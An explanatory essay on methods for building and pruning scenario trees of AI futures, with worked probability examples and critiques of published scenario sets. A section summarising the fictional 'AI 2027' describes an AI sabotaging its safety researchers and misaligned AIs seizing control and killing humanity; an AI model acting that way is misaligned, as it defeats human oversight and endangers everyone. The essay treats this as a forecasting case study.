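# Scenario trees for AI futures: how branches multiply and which ones are worth keeping

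## What is a scenario tree, and why does it grow so fast?

A scenario tree is a diagram of the ways the future could go. It begins at the root, which stands for the present. Each uncertain question splits the diagram into branches, one for each answer, and each branch leads to the next question until the questions run out. Each path from the first question to an ending represents one scenario, or one way the future could go. Decision trees are similar but also show the choices open to a decision-maker. *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) traces them to the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory.

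People who study the future of AI draw such trees partly because they disagree about so much. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training looking at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They advise governments to prepare for a range of AI futures and spend less effort debating precise probabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that the range should cover society as well as technology, since public fear, uneven adoption and political conflict may all lead to different branches.

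Suppose someone asks what the world will look like after ten more years of AI development. Nobody can answer that in one go, but it breaks into narrower questions, for instance these six:

- How fast do AI capabilities grow: slowly, steadily or abruptly?
- Who holds the strongest systems: one company, a few companies, or anyone who cares to download them?
- How do governments respond: with few binding rules, national licensing or an international agreement?
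- How well can developers control their systems: well, patchily or badly?
- How quickly do employers adopt them: slowly, quickly, or only in some industries?
- How does the public react: with acceptance, indifference or organised opposition?

Some branches represent events and others represent choices, such as the government response. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (2026), a formal treatment of scenario trees, labels some branches with an actor's options and others with an event's outcomes.

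### Multiplying along a path and adding across paths

To find how likely a path is, a forecaster needs conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of an event given that certain other events have happened. Take three events from the tree above: progress is abrupt (A), one company holds the strongest systems (B), and governments pass few binding rules (C). The chain rule of probability gives the chance of all three together:

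P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives abrupt progress a 20% chance. If progress is abrupt, rivals have little time to catch up, so she gives one company a 50% chance of ending up in front. If both happen, she gives governments a 60% chance of failing to respond in time. The probability of all three events is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.06, or 6%.

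Each factor has to be the probability given the earlier branches, because using an overall probability instead can produce the wrong answer. Suppose the same forecaster gives steady progress 50% and slow progress 30%, and thinks a single leader is 25% likely under steady progress and 10% likely under slow. Her overall probability for a single leader is then (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.50 × 0.25) + (0.30 × 0.10), or 25.5%. If she multiplied that figure by the 20% for abrupt progress, she would get about 5% for abrupt progress and a single leader together, when the correct figure is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%.

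That calculation uses two operations. Multiplicative decomposition multiplies the conditional probabilities of the steps that lead to an outcome, and additive decomposition adds the probabilities of non-overlapping routes to it. Shenoy uses both in a medical example. A disease affects 10% of patients, 80% of those who have it develop a certain internal condition, and 70% of people with the condition show a symptom. So 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70, or 5.6%, of all patients have the disease, the condition and the symptom. Three other paths also end in the symptom, because people without the disease sometimes have the condition and people without the condition sometimes show the symptom. Together, the four paths account for the 30.75% of patients who show the symptom.

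Estimates of AI risk often rely heavily on one operation or the other. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith models catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions, so its probability can never exceed that of the least likely condition. Nate Soares models it as something any one of several conditions would cause, so its probability can never fall below that of the most likely one. Real disasters mix the two patterns. Someone who distrusts both approaches can instead estimate the probability of the outcome directly, without splitting it into conditions. One reason for distrust is that multiplying many judged probabilities can make the estimate too low.

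### Counting the branches

The first question in the six-question tree produces three branches. The second splits each of those in three, making nine, and by the sixth question there are 729 paths. Their probabilities must sum to 100%, so the average path has a probability of 0.14%. If one answer to each question had a 60% chance, whatever the earlier answers, the path made of those six answers would be the likeliest in the tree, but its probability would still be under 5% (0.6^6).

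The forecaster must also assign probabilities to the branches. Each three-way split needs two, and the third follows because the three sum to 100%. The tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 such splits, so it needs 728 probabilities. A seventh question with three answers would raise the count to 2,186. With yes/no questions the tree grows more slowly but still exponentially, as n questions give 2ⁿ paths. Shenoy judged it infeasible for a computer to represent a decision problem with 50 yes/no variables as a tree, which would have more than a quadrillion paths.

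Most of those 728 numbers are needed only because the tree lets every answer depend on every earlier answer, which is often unnecessary. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their direct dependencies, needs only the probabilities of each variable's answers given the variables it directly depends on. Rahul and Chowdhury (2026), in *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, give the two counting formulas. The full set of combinations needs the product of all the answer counts, minus one, which here is 3⁶ − 1 = 728. In a network, a question with k answers needs (k − 1) numbers for each combination of answers to the questions it directly depends on. If every uncertainty after the first depends directly on only one other, the first needs 2 numbers and each of the remaining five needs 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 32.

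Those 32 numbers still fix the probability of all 729 paths, but only under an assumption such as that public reaction depends on how quickly employers adopt AI and, once we know that, on nothing else in the tree. If public reaction depended directly on all five other questions, we would need 2 × 243 = 486 numbers for that question alone, and most of the reduction would be lost.

### Computing, judging, understanding

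The growth of a tree causes three problems, and computers have eased only one of them, the work of calculation. A laptop can multiply out 729 paths in an instant. For much larger problems, software can work from a network without listing the paths, or merge identical parts of a tree, as Shenoy does in the medical example.

Judging the probabilities is slower. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013, originally from 1999) describes a diagram for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus that needed almost 3,000 probabilities. Patient records and published studies yielded almost nothing usable, so the researchers relied on the experience of two oncologists. Established ways of getting probabilities from experts, such as asking them to compare a medical event with a lottery, took far too long. The researchers then wrote each question as a short description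 of a patient beside a scale marked with words and numbers, and the doctors answered 150 to 200 an hour. At that pace, 728 probabilities would take four or five hours and 32 would take about ten minutes. Those times exclude some ten hours of preparation before each interview, and the researchers had told the doctors that rough answers would do. The doctors had also treated the disease for years, and nobody has that kind of experience with abrupt AI progress.

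The questions also get harder. Deep in the tree, a forecaster has to estimate how likely organised opposition is if progress is abrupt, a single company leads, there are few rules, control is patchy and adoption is slow. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025) notes that people without training in probability struggle to understand interactions among many factors, and that the number of judgements "can quickly become enormous".

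AI models have made probability judgments cheap to collect. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked each of seven models 1,590 probability questions, at a cost of about $1 to $70 per model. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly and, in separate conversations, estimated the other probabilities needed to calculate it. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and calculated figures differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Three others contradicted themselves substantially, even when the questions were reworded. The questions were closed puzzles that supplied all the evidence, which makes them much easier to judge than the next decade of AI.

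Language models' probabilities become less consistent when questions are linked, which is a problem for scenario trees because their questions are linked. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns and measured how much a gambler could win for certain by betting against the models' stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of return, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined instead of their sum, 78.33%. A gambler could make about a cent per dollar staked, whatever the market did. In their closer study of one model, such contradictions grew when they added questions that linked two stocks or several days. Rahul and Chowdhury, who use panels of AI agents to fill in the numbers for a network, reasonably call the result a first pass and no replacement for data.

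A list of 729 endings, most with a probability well under 1%, gives a minister or a laboratory director very little to act on, so AI scenario writers reduce the number. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) identifies six constraints that could act as branch points, including limits on machines' autonomy, on their ability to improve themselves and on the energy that computing requires. Even with only two answers each, six constraints would allow 64 combinations. The paper names four futures: one dominant superintelligence, several rivals that keep one another in check, an "ecosystem" of interdependent machines that nobody can switch off, and machines that never reach human level.

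Even a bigger tree may leave out the future that actually happens. *Polyscene* (2026) describes software that writes one scenario for each possible outcome of a topic within a set budget. The paper acknowledges that an event missing from the underlying model never appears in any scenario, however common it is in reality. A partial remedy is to add a remainder branch, labelled "anything else", which holds the probability of futures nobody listed.

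### Other ways to lay out the future

Several methods address the same uncertainties as a full tree with far fewer branches, and each suits a different question. One is the scenario matrix, a grid of futures that combines the possible values of a few chosen uncertainties. Planners use it to identify the broadly different futures a plan must cope with. In *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009), a committee chose three factors for future military operations (fire superiority, negotiating ability and logistics) and kept only three combinations, selected so that a plan suited to one would fail in another.

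A narrative scenario is a single detailed story of how the world could get from the present to a particular ending, step by step.

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from a failure to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) definition, *Fault tree*, analysts trace the causes back until they reach equipment or human actions with known failure rates. An event tree works forward from something that has gone wrong to its possible consequences. In a nuclear plant, its branches record whether each safety system works, and the sequences end in safe recovery or damage to the reactor core, according to the NRC's *Event tree*. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds of tree to AI. Its fault tree starts from an election destabilised by AI-made disinformation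 and traces the possible causes. Its event tree starts from the release of a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes and follows the possible damage.

A conditional tree is a small tree of forecasting questions chosen because their answers would shift a forecast of some final outcome. It is for people who want to know what to watch for. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built one around whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

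### Good probabilities and useful ones

A forecaster is well calibrated when her probabilities match frequencies, so that events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Consistency is a weaker standard. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of these among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The shortage is worse for whole paths, because only one of the 729 will happen.

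Even a well-calibrated forecast may be useless to the person who receives it. Sarma and colleagues complain that an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. A branch or question is decision-relevant if it could change which available action is best.

An improbable path may still deserve a place in the tree because it can affect which decision is best. Sarma and colleagues compare such paths to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11, for which governments need full plans even if they think the event unlikely. In Shenoy's medical example, a physician scores each result from 0 to 10. For patients with the symptom, treatment averages 5.76 and no treatment 5.60, so she treats them. If she deletes the path on which the patient has the disease, the condition and the symptom, which has a probability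 of 5.6%, the average for treatment drops to 4.82 and the average for no treatment rises to 6.85. She then sends all these patients home, including those for whom going untreated scores 0. If she instead deletes the path on which a patient with the symptom has neither the disease nor the condition, she still treats, even though that path is nearly three times as probable, at 15.3%.

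## How do scenario matrices reduce many futures to a few?

The quickest way to cut 729 paths to a handful is to drop most of the questions, and a two-by-two matrix keeps only two. *Polyscene* describes the usual setting as a workshop in which a small group of experts picks the two influences on the future that they consider most uncertain and combines them to develop four themes.

Suppose a labour ministry wants to decide how much adult retraining to fund. Its staff would take four steps.

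1. List the driving forces, meaning anything outside the ministry's control that could change how much retraining people need. The six questions about AI go on the list, along with such things as an ageing workforce.
2. Rate each force for importance and for uncertainty. Ageing matters a great deal but is easy to predict, so it appears in every story as background. Which company leads in AI is uncertain but makes little difference to retraining.
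3. Cross the two forces that rate highest on both counts. Here those are probably how fast AI capabilities grow and how quickly employers adopt them. The staff take two contrasting values of each: slow or abrupt growth, and slow or quick adoption.
4. Write up the four combinations. Abrupt growth with quick adoption puts many office workers out of a job within a few years. Abrupt growth with slow adoption threatens the same jobs but gives the ministry time. Slow growth with quick adoption changes most jobs a little, so short courses may be enough. If both are slow, the current budget will do.

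These axes suit the ministry because it would need a different budget in each of the four stories. A defence ministry starting from the same list would probably choose two other forces as its axes.

Each square of the matrix covers 81 of the tree's 729 paths, because the other four questions still have three answers each, but the square's story follows only one of them. Another 405 paths include a middle answer, such as steady growth, to at least one of the matrix's two questions, so they belong to no square. The forecaster in the earlier example gave steady growth a 50% chance, so at least half of her probability lies outside the matrix.

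Planners may not write up all four squares. *Polyscene* gives a simplified version of an exercise that the oil company Shell ran in 1972. Its two uncertainties are whether the oil-exporting countries act together and whether the Middle East goes to war. It has stories for only two of the four combinations. In one, war breaks out and a united cartel cuts off oil. In the other, the cartel falls apart, the region stays at peace and growth continues. There is no story for a united cartel in a peaceful region, which was what Shell expected at the time. Shell's real scenarios dealt with oil revenues and supply, not war. When the embargo came in October 1973, Shell's managers had already worked through a similar disruption.

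The scenarios depend on the list in step 1 and the ratings in step 2, and both are easy to get wrong. Costa and Aparicio (2025), in *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, searched an academic database for articles on AI and society and used software to sort them into six topics. They rated three topics high for both impact and uncertainty: AI in education, renewable energy, and financial technology. Their four scenarios, from an "optimistic future" to an "economic downturn", describe what happens to those three. Because the topics reflect what academics publish, the control and ownership of AI systems were never considered as candidates.

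### Striking out what cannot coexist

Morphological analysis can handle more factors and more values than a two-by-two matrix. The analyst lists every value of every factor, compares the values two at a time, and rules out the pairs that cannot coexist. Ruling out a pair also eliminates every combination that contains it.

Take three questions from the tree: how fast capabilities grow (slowly, steadily or abruptly), who holds the strongest systems (one company, a few companies, or anyone who downloads them), and how governments respond (few binding rules, national licensing or an international agreement). There are 27 combinations. An analyst might strike out six pairs:

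- slow growth and a single leader, because rivals would have time to catch up
- slow growth and an international agreement, because governments would see no urgency
- abrupt growth and an international agreement, because treaties take years to negotiate
- abrupt growth and downloadable systems, because the free versions would fall behind
- downloadable systems and national licensing, because nobody could enforce the licences
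- downloadable systems and an international agreement, for the same reason

To reduce the fourteen surviving combinations to three, the analyst can look for the ones that differ most. Only two sets of three have members that all differ from one another on every factor. One set consists of slow growth with downloadable systems and few rules; steady growth with a few leading companies and an international agreement; and abrupt growth with one leading company and national licensing. The other set is the same except that steady growth is paired with one leading company and abrupt growth with a few.

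This way of choosing ignores probability, though either set would give a workshop plenty to discuss. The earlier forecaster gave a 6% chance to abrupt growth with a single leader and few binding rules. The first set leaves that future out and includes the version with national licensing, which by her figures has a chance of at most 4% (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40). The omitted future, in which one company pulls ahead and no government is ready, is arguably the one a government most needs to think about.

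Morphological analysis can handle large grids because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Six questions with three answers each have 729 combinations but only 135 pairs of answers to check (15 pairs of questions, with nine pairs of answers for each), and ruling out one pair eliminates the 81 combinations that contain it.

The word "cannot" is too strong, because none of the six pairs above is strictly impossible. For instance, a company that made an abrupt advance could publish its system for anyone to download. In practice, analysts strike out pairs they find hard to believe, which implicitly assigns zero probability to every future containing those pairs. Pairwise checks also miss clashes that appear only when three values are combined.

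Cross-impact balances replace the yes-or-no judgement with a score. The analyst rates how strongly each value of one factor encourages or discourages each value of every other factor, commonly on a scale from −3 to +3. A combination is kept only if each of its values scores at least as high as the alternatives for that factor, after adding up the scores from all the other values in the combination. Suppose abrupt growth scores +2 for few binding rules, −1 for licensing and −1 for an international agreement, because governments struggle to keep up. A single leading company scores −2, +3 and −1, because one company is easy to regulate. The totals are 0 for few rules, +2 for licensing and −2 for an agreement, so the combination of abrupt growth, a single leader and few rules is dropped. The scores are still opinions, but a critic can see which ones ruled out a given combination.

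*Polyscene* points out that both methods produce endings without the events that lead to them. An ending can look consistent when those events are not. In its Shell example, a united cartel imposes an embargo and then splits. Each step is possible when it happens, but together they leave an embargo that nobody is enforcing. The software therefore checks every stage of a story, not only the last.

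### Selecting for difference

*Polyscene*'s largest example deals with war among six countries. Each of the 15 pairs of countries may or may not be at war, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The software starts from the countries' relations on 1 January 2021 and allows up to five events. Each action by a country has to serve one of its aims, answer an action against it, or prepare for a later step that does. The events must change something the analyst cares about and lead to an outcome that differs from what the organisation already expects. The software then keeps one story for each distinct outcome and does not rank the stories by likelihood.

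The model produces eight stories, which together put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war. Those five include all three pairs that went to war by the start of 2026. Five pairs drawn at random would include any three given pairs only about 2% of the time. The result is less impressive than that figure suggests, because the researchers published the model after the wars and could have chosen its countries and rules with them in mind. In a second example, on shipping, the stories about the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023, but not the production stops of January 2024.

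Because every scenario must upset expectations, the expected future never appears in the set. In the Shell example, the software could not return a united cartel in a peaceful region. That makes sense for a company whose managers already plan for the expected future, but a reader who treats the set as a full list of what may happen will overlook the most obvious possibility.

### How published AI scenarios made the cut

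In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote a set of AI scenarios for 2030, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which it later replaced with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out four scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, offers three scenarios to a panel of AI experts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports their answers.

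| Exercise | What went in | Possible combinations | What came out | How the number fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 set | 5 uncertainties, 2 extremes each | 32 | 5 scenarios | Consistency checks left 13, then experts voted |
| GO-Science, 2026 set | 6 uncertainties, each on a 5-point scale | 15,625 | 5 scenarios | Three speeds of progress, then research and expert judgement |
| Hobbs and colleagues | 10 uncertainties | 1,024, with two outcomes each | 4 scenarios and 8 variants | One scale, from stalled to accelerating progress |
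| Murphy and colleagues | 9 areas of ability | 19,683, with three speeds each | 3 scenarios | One scale, from slow to rapid progress |

GO-Science gives the count of 32 itself. The other counts were calculated to show how many futures each set would have had to cover if its makers had crossed everything they discussed.

Only the 2023 exercise followed the textbook method closely. More than 70 experts contributed, and the final vote favoured the combinations they judged most diverse and informative. In 2026 GO-Science treated AI's effect on jobs and how widely people use AI as separate uncertainties. That change alone doubled the number of extreme combinations from 32 to 64, but the number of scenarios stayed at five. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also used morphological analysis and arrived at five. Groups seem to settle on as many scenarios as people in a meeting can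 keep in mind, whatever the size of the grid.

Hobbs and colleagues kept the number of scenarios small by not crossing their uncertainties. They discuss ten, including whether larger models will keep improving, whether AI will learn to pick up new skills after release, and how far AI will speed up its own development. Their main scenarios assume that the relative speeds at which AI's abilities improve stay as they are now, so the scenarios differ only in whether overall progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Two variants of each scenario loosen this assumption. In "Simple Robots", for example, progress slows overall, but AI's scores for handling objects and for acting in the physical world each rise from 2 to 3 out of 5.

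A single scale of this kind merges futures that need different responses. According to Hobbs and colleagues, progress could stall because of technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution or government policy. AI would have much the same abilities in 2030 in each case. But a finance ministry would care a great deal whether the cause was a crash in technology investment, and it cannot tell from the scenario which cause to plan for.

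Scenario sets also go out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025. In their lowest scenario, where progress stalls, the longest software task that AI can finish half the time would take a human expert about four hours in 2030, twice the starting level. GO-Science puts the figure at 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, so on this measure AI had already passed the scenario's 2030 level. Progress could still stall in areas that are harder to test than software.

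### What does 23% mean when the choice is one of three?

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI ability at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write respectable short stories, and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panellists choose the scenario that fits best overall, even if they expect fast progress in some areas and slow progress in others. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

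Critics objected that neither figure is the probability of the scenario as written. The three options cover every possible future only because panellists must pick the nearest one. If progress stopped tomorrow, that would count as "slow", even though AI would fall well short of the slow scenario's description. So the 28% includes the stalled future that Hobbs and colleagues treat separately. One critic added that the slow scenario is so ambitious that calling it "slow" may push estimates up. One of the panel's researchers replied that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The researcher also said that the institute had accepted an incomplete set of scenarios because adding more would make the survey longer and the answers worse.

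"Nearest" is also hard to judge, because people can reasonably weigh abilities differently. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' report gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. An AI that solves one goes beyond the slow scenario, in which scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human work. A panellist in 2030 who looks at mathematics might therefore choose "rapid", while one who looks at household robots might choose "slow".

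The most serious objection concerned what the question actually asked. It did not ask how likely each scenario was. It asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one at the end of 2030. The best forecast of that percentage is

(chance of rapid progress × share who would then choose "rapid") + (chance of anything else × share who would choose "rapid" anyway)

Two people with very different beliefs can give the same answer. One thinks rapid progress is 23% likely and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, so she answers 23%. Another thinks it is 5% likely, but expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it does not. Her answer is (0.05 × 0.80) + (0.95 × 0.20), which is also 23%. Some panellists probably did no such calculation, and at least one admitted to misreading the question. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions,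 and nobody can now separate them.

The institute's researchers asked the question this way so that they could score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Asking what the panel will say also reduces the influence of a stubborn panellist who would answer "rapid" whatever happened. The researchers added that this was one question among 18 and had little effect on the report's main findings. They accepted that the report had worded the result wrongly, and the corrected version says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

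The critics were right about what the 23% means, though the researchers had good reason to want something they could score. Asking separately how likely each scenario is and how the panel will vote would satisfy both groups. Until someone does that, the 23% is weak evidence about the chance of rapid progress.

Researchers have also used the rapid scenario without the vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round in which respondents estimated when such a scenario would arrive. Tetlock and co-authors (2026) asked economists and others how the US economy would fare if a rapid scenario came about. Respondents still have to interpret a description that covers many abilities, but they no longer have to guess how other people will interpret it.

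### The futures that the axes leave out

A group can discuss three to five scenarios in a day and test a policy against each one. That is an advantage over 729 paths, and over a single detailed story such as *AI 2027*, which gives a planner only one future to test against. The drawback is that whoever chooses and combines the axes also decides which futures to leave out, and the finished scenarios don't show those decisions.

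The scores that GO-Science published for its 2023 set make some of them visible. It rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, with 5 the highest:

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperation between countries | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
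| Capability | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, so the set could not show a department what a cooperative world would mean for its plans. Access and safety also move in opposite directions. Both scenarios with wide access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with narrow access score 4 or 5. A reader could easily conclude that open systems are dangerous and closed ones safe, because the set contains no example of the reverse.

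The 2026 set fills some of these gaps. "Augmented Growth" has strong international cooperation, and in "Take-Off" a few developers control insecure systems. The most open scenario, "Open Frontier", still has weak security.

GO-Science deliberately left largely benign or favourable futures out of its 2023 scenarios, because the scenarios exclude new UK policies and most of the experts thought good outcomes would require them. Sarma and colleagues offer some support for this choice, arguing that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. The argument is convincing for emergency plans but weaker where caution means giving up benefits, as when a health service decides how freely doctors may use AI. A government that studies only troubled futures will not see what it loses by holding back.

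GO-Science's 2026 scenarios leave another gap because they generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. GO-Science acknowledges that laws, culture or limited access could keep adoption low even if capability is high, and that fewer people might then lose their jobs. This combination is the labour ministry's second square, abrupt growth with slow adoption, in which the ministry has time to retrain people before they lose their jobs.

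## What can one detailed story of the future tell a decision-maker?

A narrative scenario describes one future in detail and leaves out the other branches of the tree, while a scenario matrix covers several futures briefly. The best-known narrative scenario about AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published online that April. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the project, a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI.

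The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its research. China steals a copy of one system early in 2027. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a newer system that is better at AI research than any human. Its safety researchers then find signs that this system is sabotaging their work. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system, when the evidence is circumstantial and the leading Chinese company is only two months behind.

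As a scenario tree, *AI 2027* has one split, at the committee's decision whether to carry on or slow down. If the committee carries on, AIs whose goals differ from their makers' end up running everything, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, which turns out to work, and humans stay in control.

Kokotajlo had tried the method in August 2021, in *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had come true, wrote 2023 on that assumption, and carried on to 2026. Each chapter therefore depends on all the chapters before it, as in the chain rule. For *AI 2027*, the team worked forwards in the same way to an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than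 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

The AI 2027 team wrote the disastrous ending first because it seemed more plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's decision and wrote the course of events they thought most likely to leave humans in control. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they added this second ending to show what success might look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending in which the world takes much longer than two or three months to make its AI safe, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic. Lifland counts that failure as one of the exercise's useful results.

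### How likely is the story?

Lifland says they tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as when AI overtakes humans and how far the government steps in. But they also forced themselves to choose specific details, such as the misbehaving AIs' goals, and he recalls giving their choice of goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

A detailed story is unlikely to come true in full, even if each event in it is likely. Suppose a story contains twenty events, each 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all twenty happen is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that the group honed hundreds of predictions before turning them into a narrative. If 200 predictions were each 99% likely given that the earlier ones had come true, the chance of all of them coming true would be 13%. In Asterisk's *Before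 he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo says that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, but that he finds it worth writing anyway.

The 12% is the probability of only one path, however, and other paths may reach the same ending. Lifland thinks that once everyone defers to AIs with the wrong goals, disaster follows by one means or another, so the biological weapon is only an example. A story follows one path, so it cannot give the probability of the ending. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, a post on a forecasting blog, complains that people debating AI find a hole in one disaster story and conclude that there is little to fear, when they should ask what share of all possible futures go badly. It adds that optimists' stories are just as easy to refute.

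A story can also mislead when every step in it is the most likely one. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chooses the most likely event will never include anything extraordinary, yet the chance of three years passing without such an event is only 0.97³⁶, or 33%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few such events, though he notes that critics could easily have attacked any particular one.

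The date in the title has a similar problem. When the team published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to overtake humans, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not) were later. The gap can be several years. According to *Thoughts on AI 2027* by MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, forecasts on the sites Metaculus and Manifold peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with only about one future in five moving faster. Few people who know only the title would guess that, and in November 2025 the project added a note to the website to clear up the confusion.

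### The invasion of Poland

Extra detail makes a story less likely to be true but often makes it sound more likely. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is always a mistake, because every future in which both events happen is also a future in which each of them happens.

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a test of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Each person chose from nine values, from less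 than 0.01% to 50% or more.

The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension. (These are geometric means, which suit answers spread over a wide range.) So the forecasters gave the more detailed event more than three times the probability of the simpler one. The gap was smaller for oil. Estimates averaged 0.22% for a 30% fall in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall combined with a sharp rise in prices.

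An invasion of Poland would be an obvious reason for a diplomatic break. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen, and that the easier judgement raises their estimate of the chance of both.

No forecaster in Istanbul saw both versions, so none contradicted himself, and the experiment doesn't show which average was wrong. The group that answered only about diplomatic relations may have forgotten about Poland and guessed too low. If so, the scenario helped the other group by reminding them of that route, though it didn't help them judge how likely it was. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

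They also found a way to reduce the error. In one version of a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When the researchers also asked what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. When they asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages, it was 25%, and with both changes it was 11%. Someone presenting a scenario could use the same approach by asking readers how many of 100 possible futures contain the first event, then how many contain both the first and the second. The survey question was much simpler than a story about superhuman AI, so the approach may work less well there.

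### What a writer learns from having to say what happens next

The labour ministry can plan its retraining budget for any of the four squares in its matrix without asking how long that situation will last. A detailed story has to continue into the following year, so the ministry would have to consider this. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* considers the idea that retraining will work for AI because it worked for earlier waves of automation. Suppose AI can do all office work. The displaced workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The success of retraining would then depend on whether there are enough of those jobs and how long AI researchers take to build robots that can do the manual ones too.

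The AI Futures Project's staff caught an inconsistency of their own this way. In a draft, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before AI could fully replace programmers, but they noticed that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and the change altered their policy priorities in the real world. *AI 2040*, the follow-up they published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

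Writing a story can also raise questions that nobody had thought to ask. Kokotajlo told Asterisk that he hadn't wondered how chatbots would come to see their own place in the world until he reached that part of his 2021 story.

Lifland argues that stories move people more than abstract arguments do, and that readers are more likely to finish them. That is an advantage if the danger is real and officials are ignoring it, but a drawback if they then act on the story as if it were a forecast.

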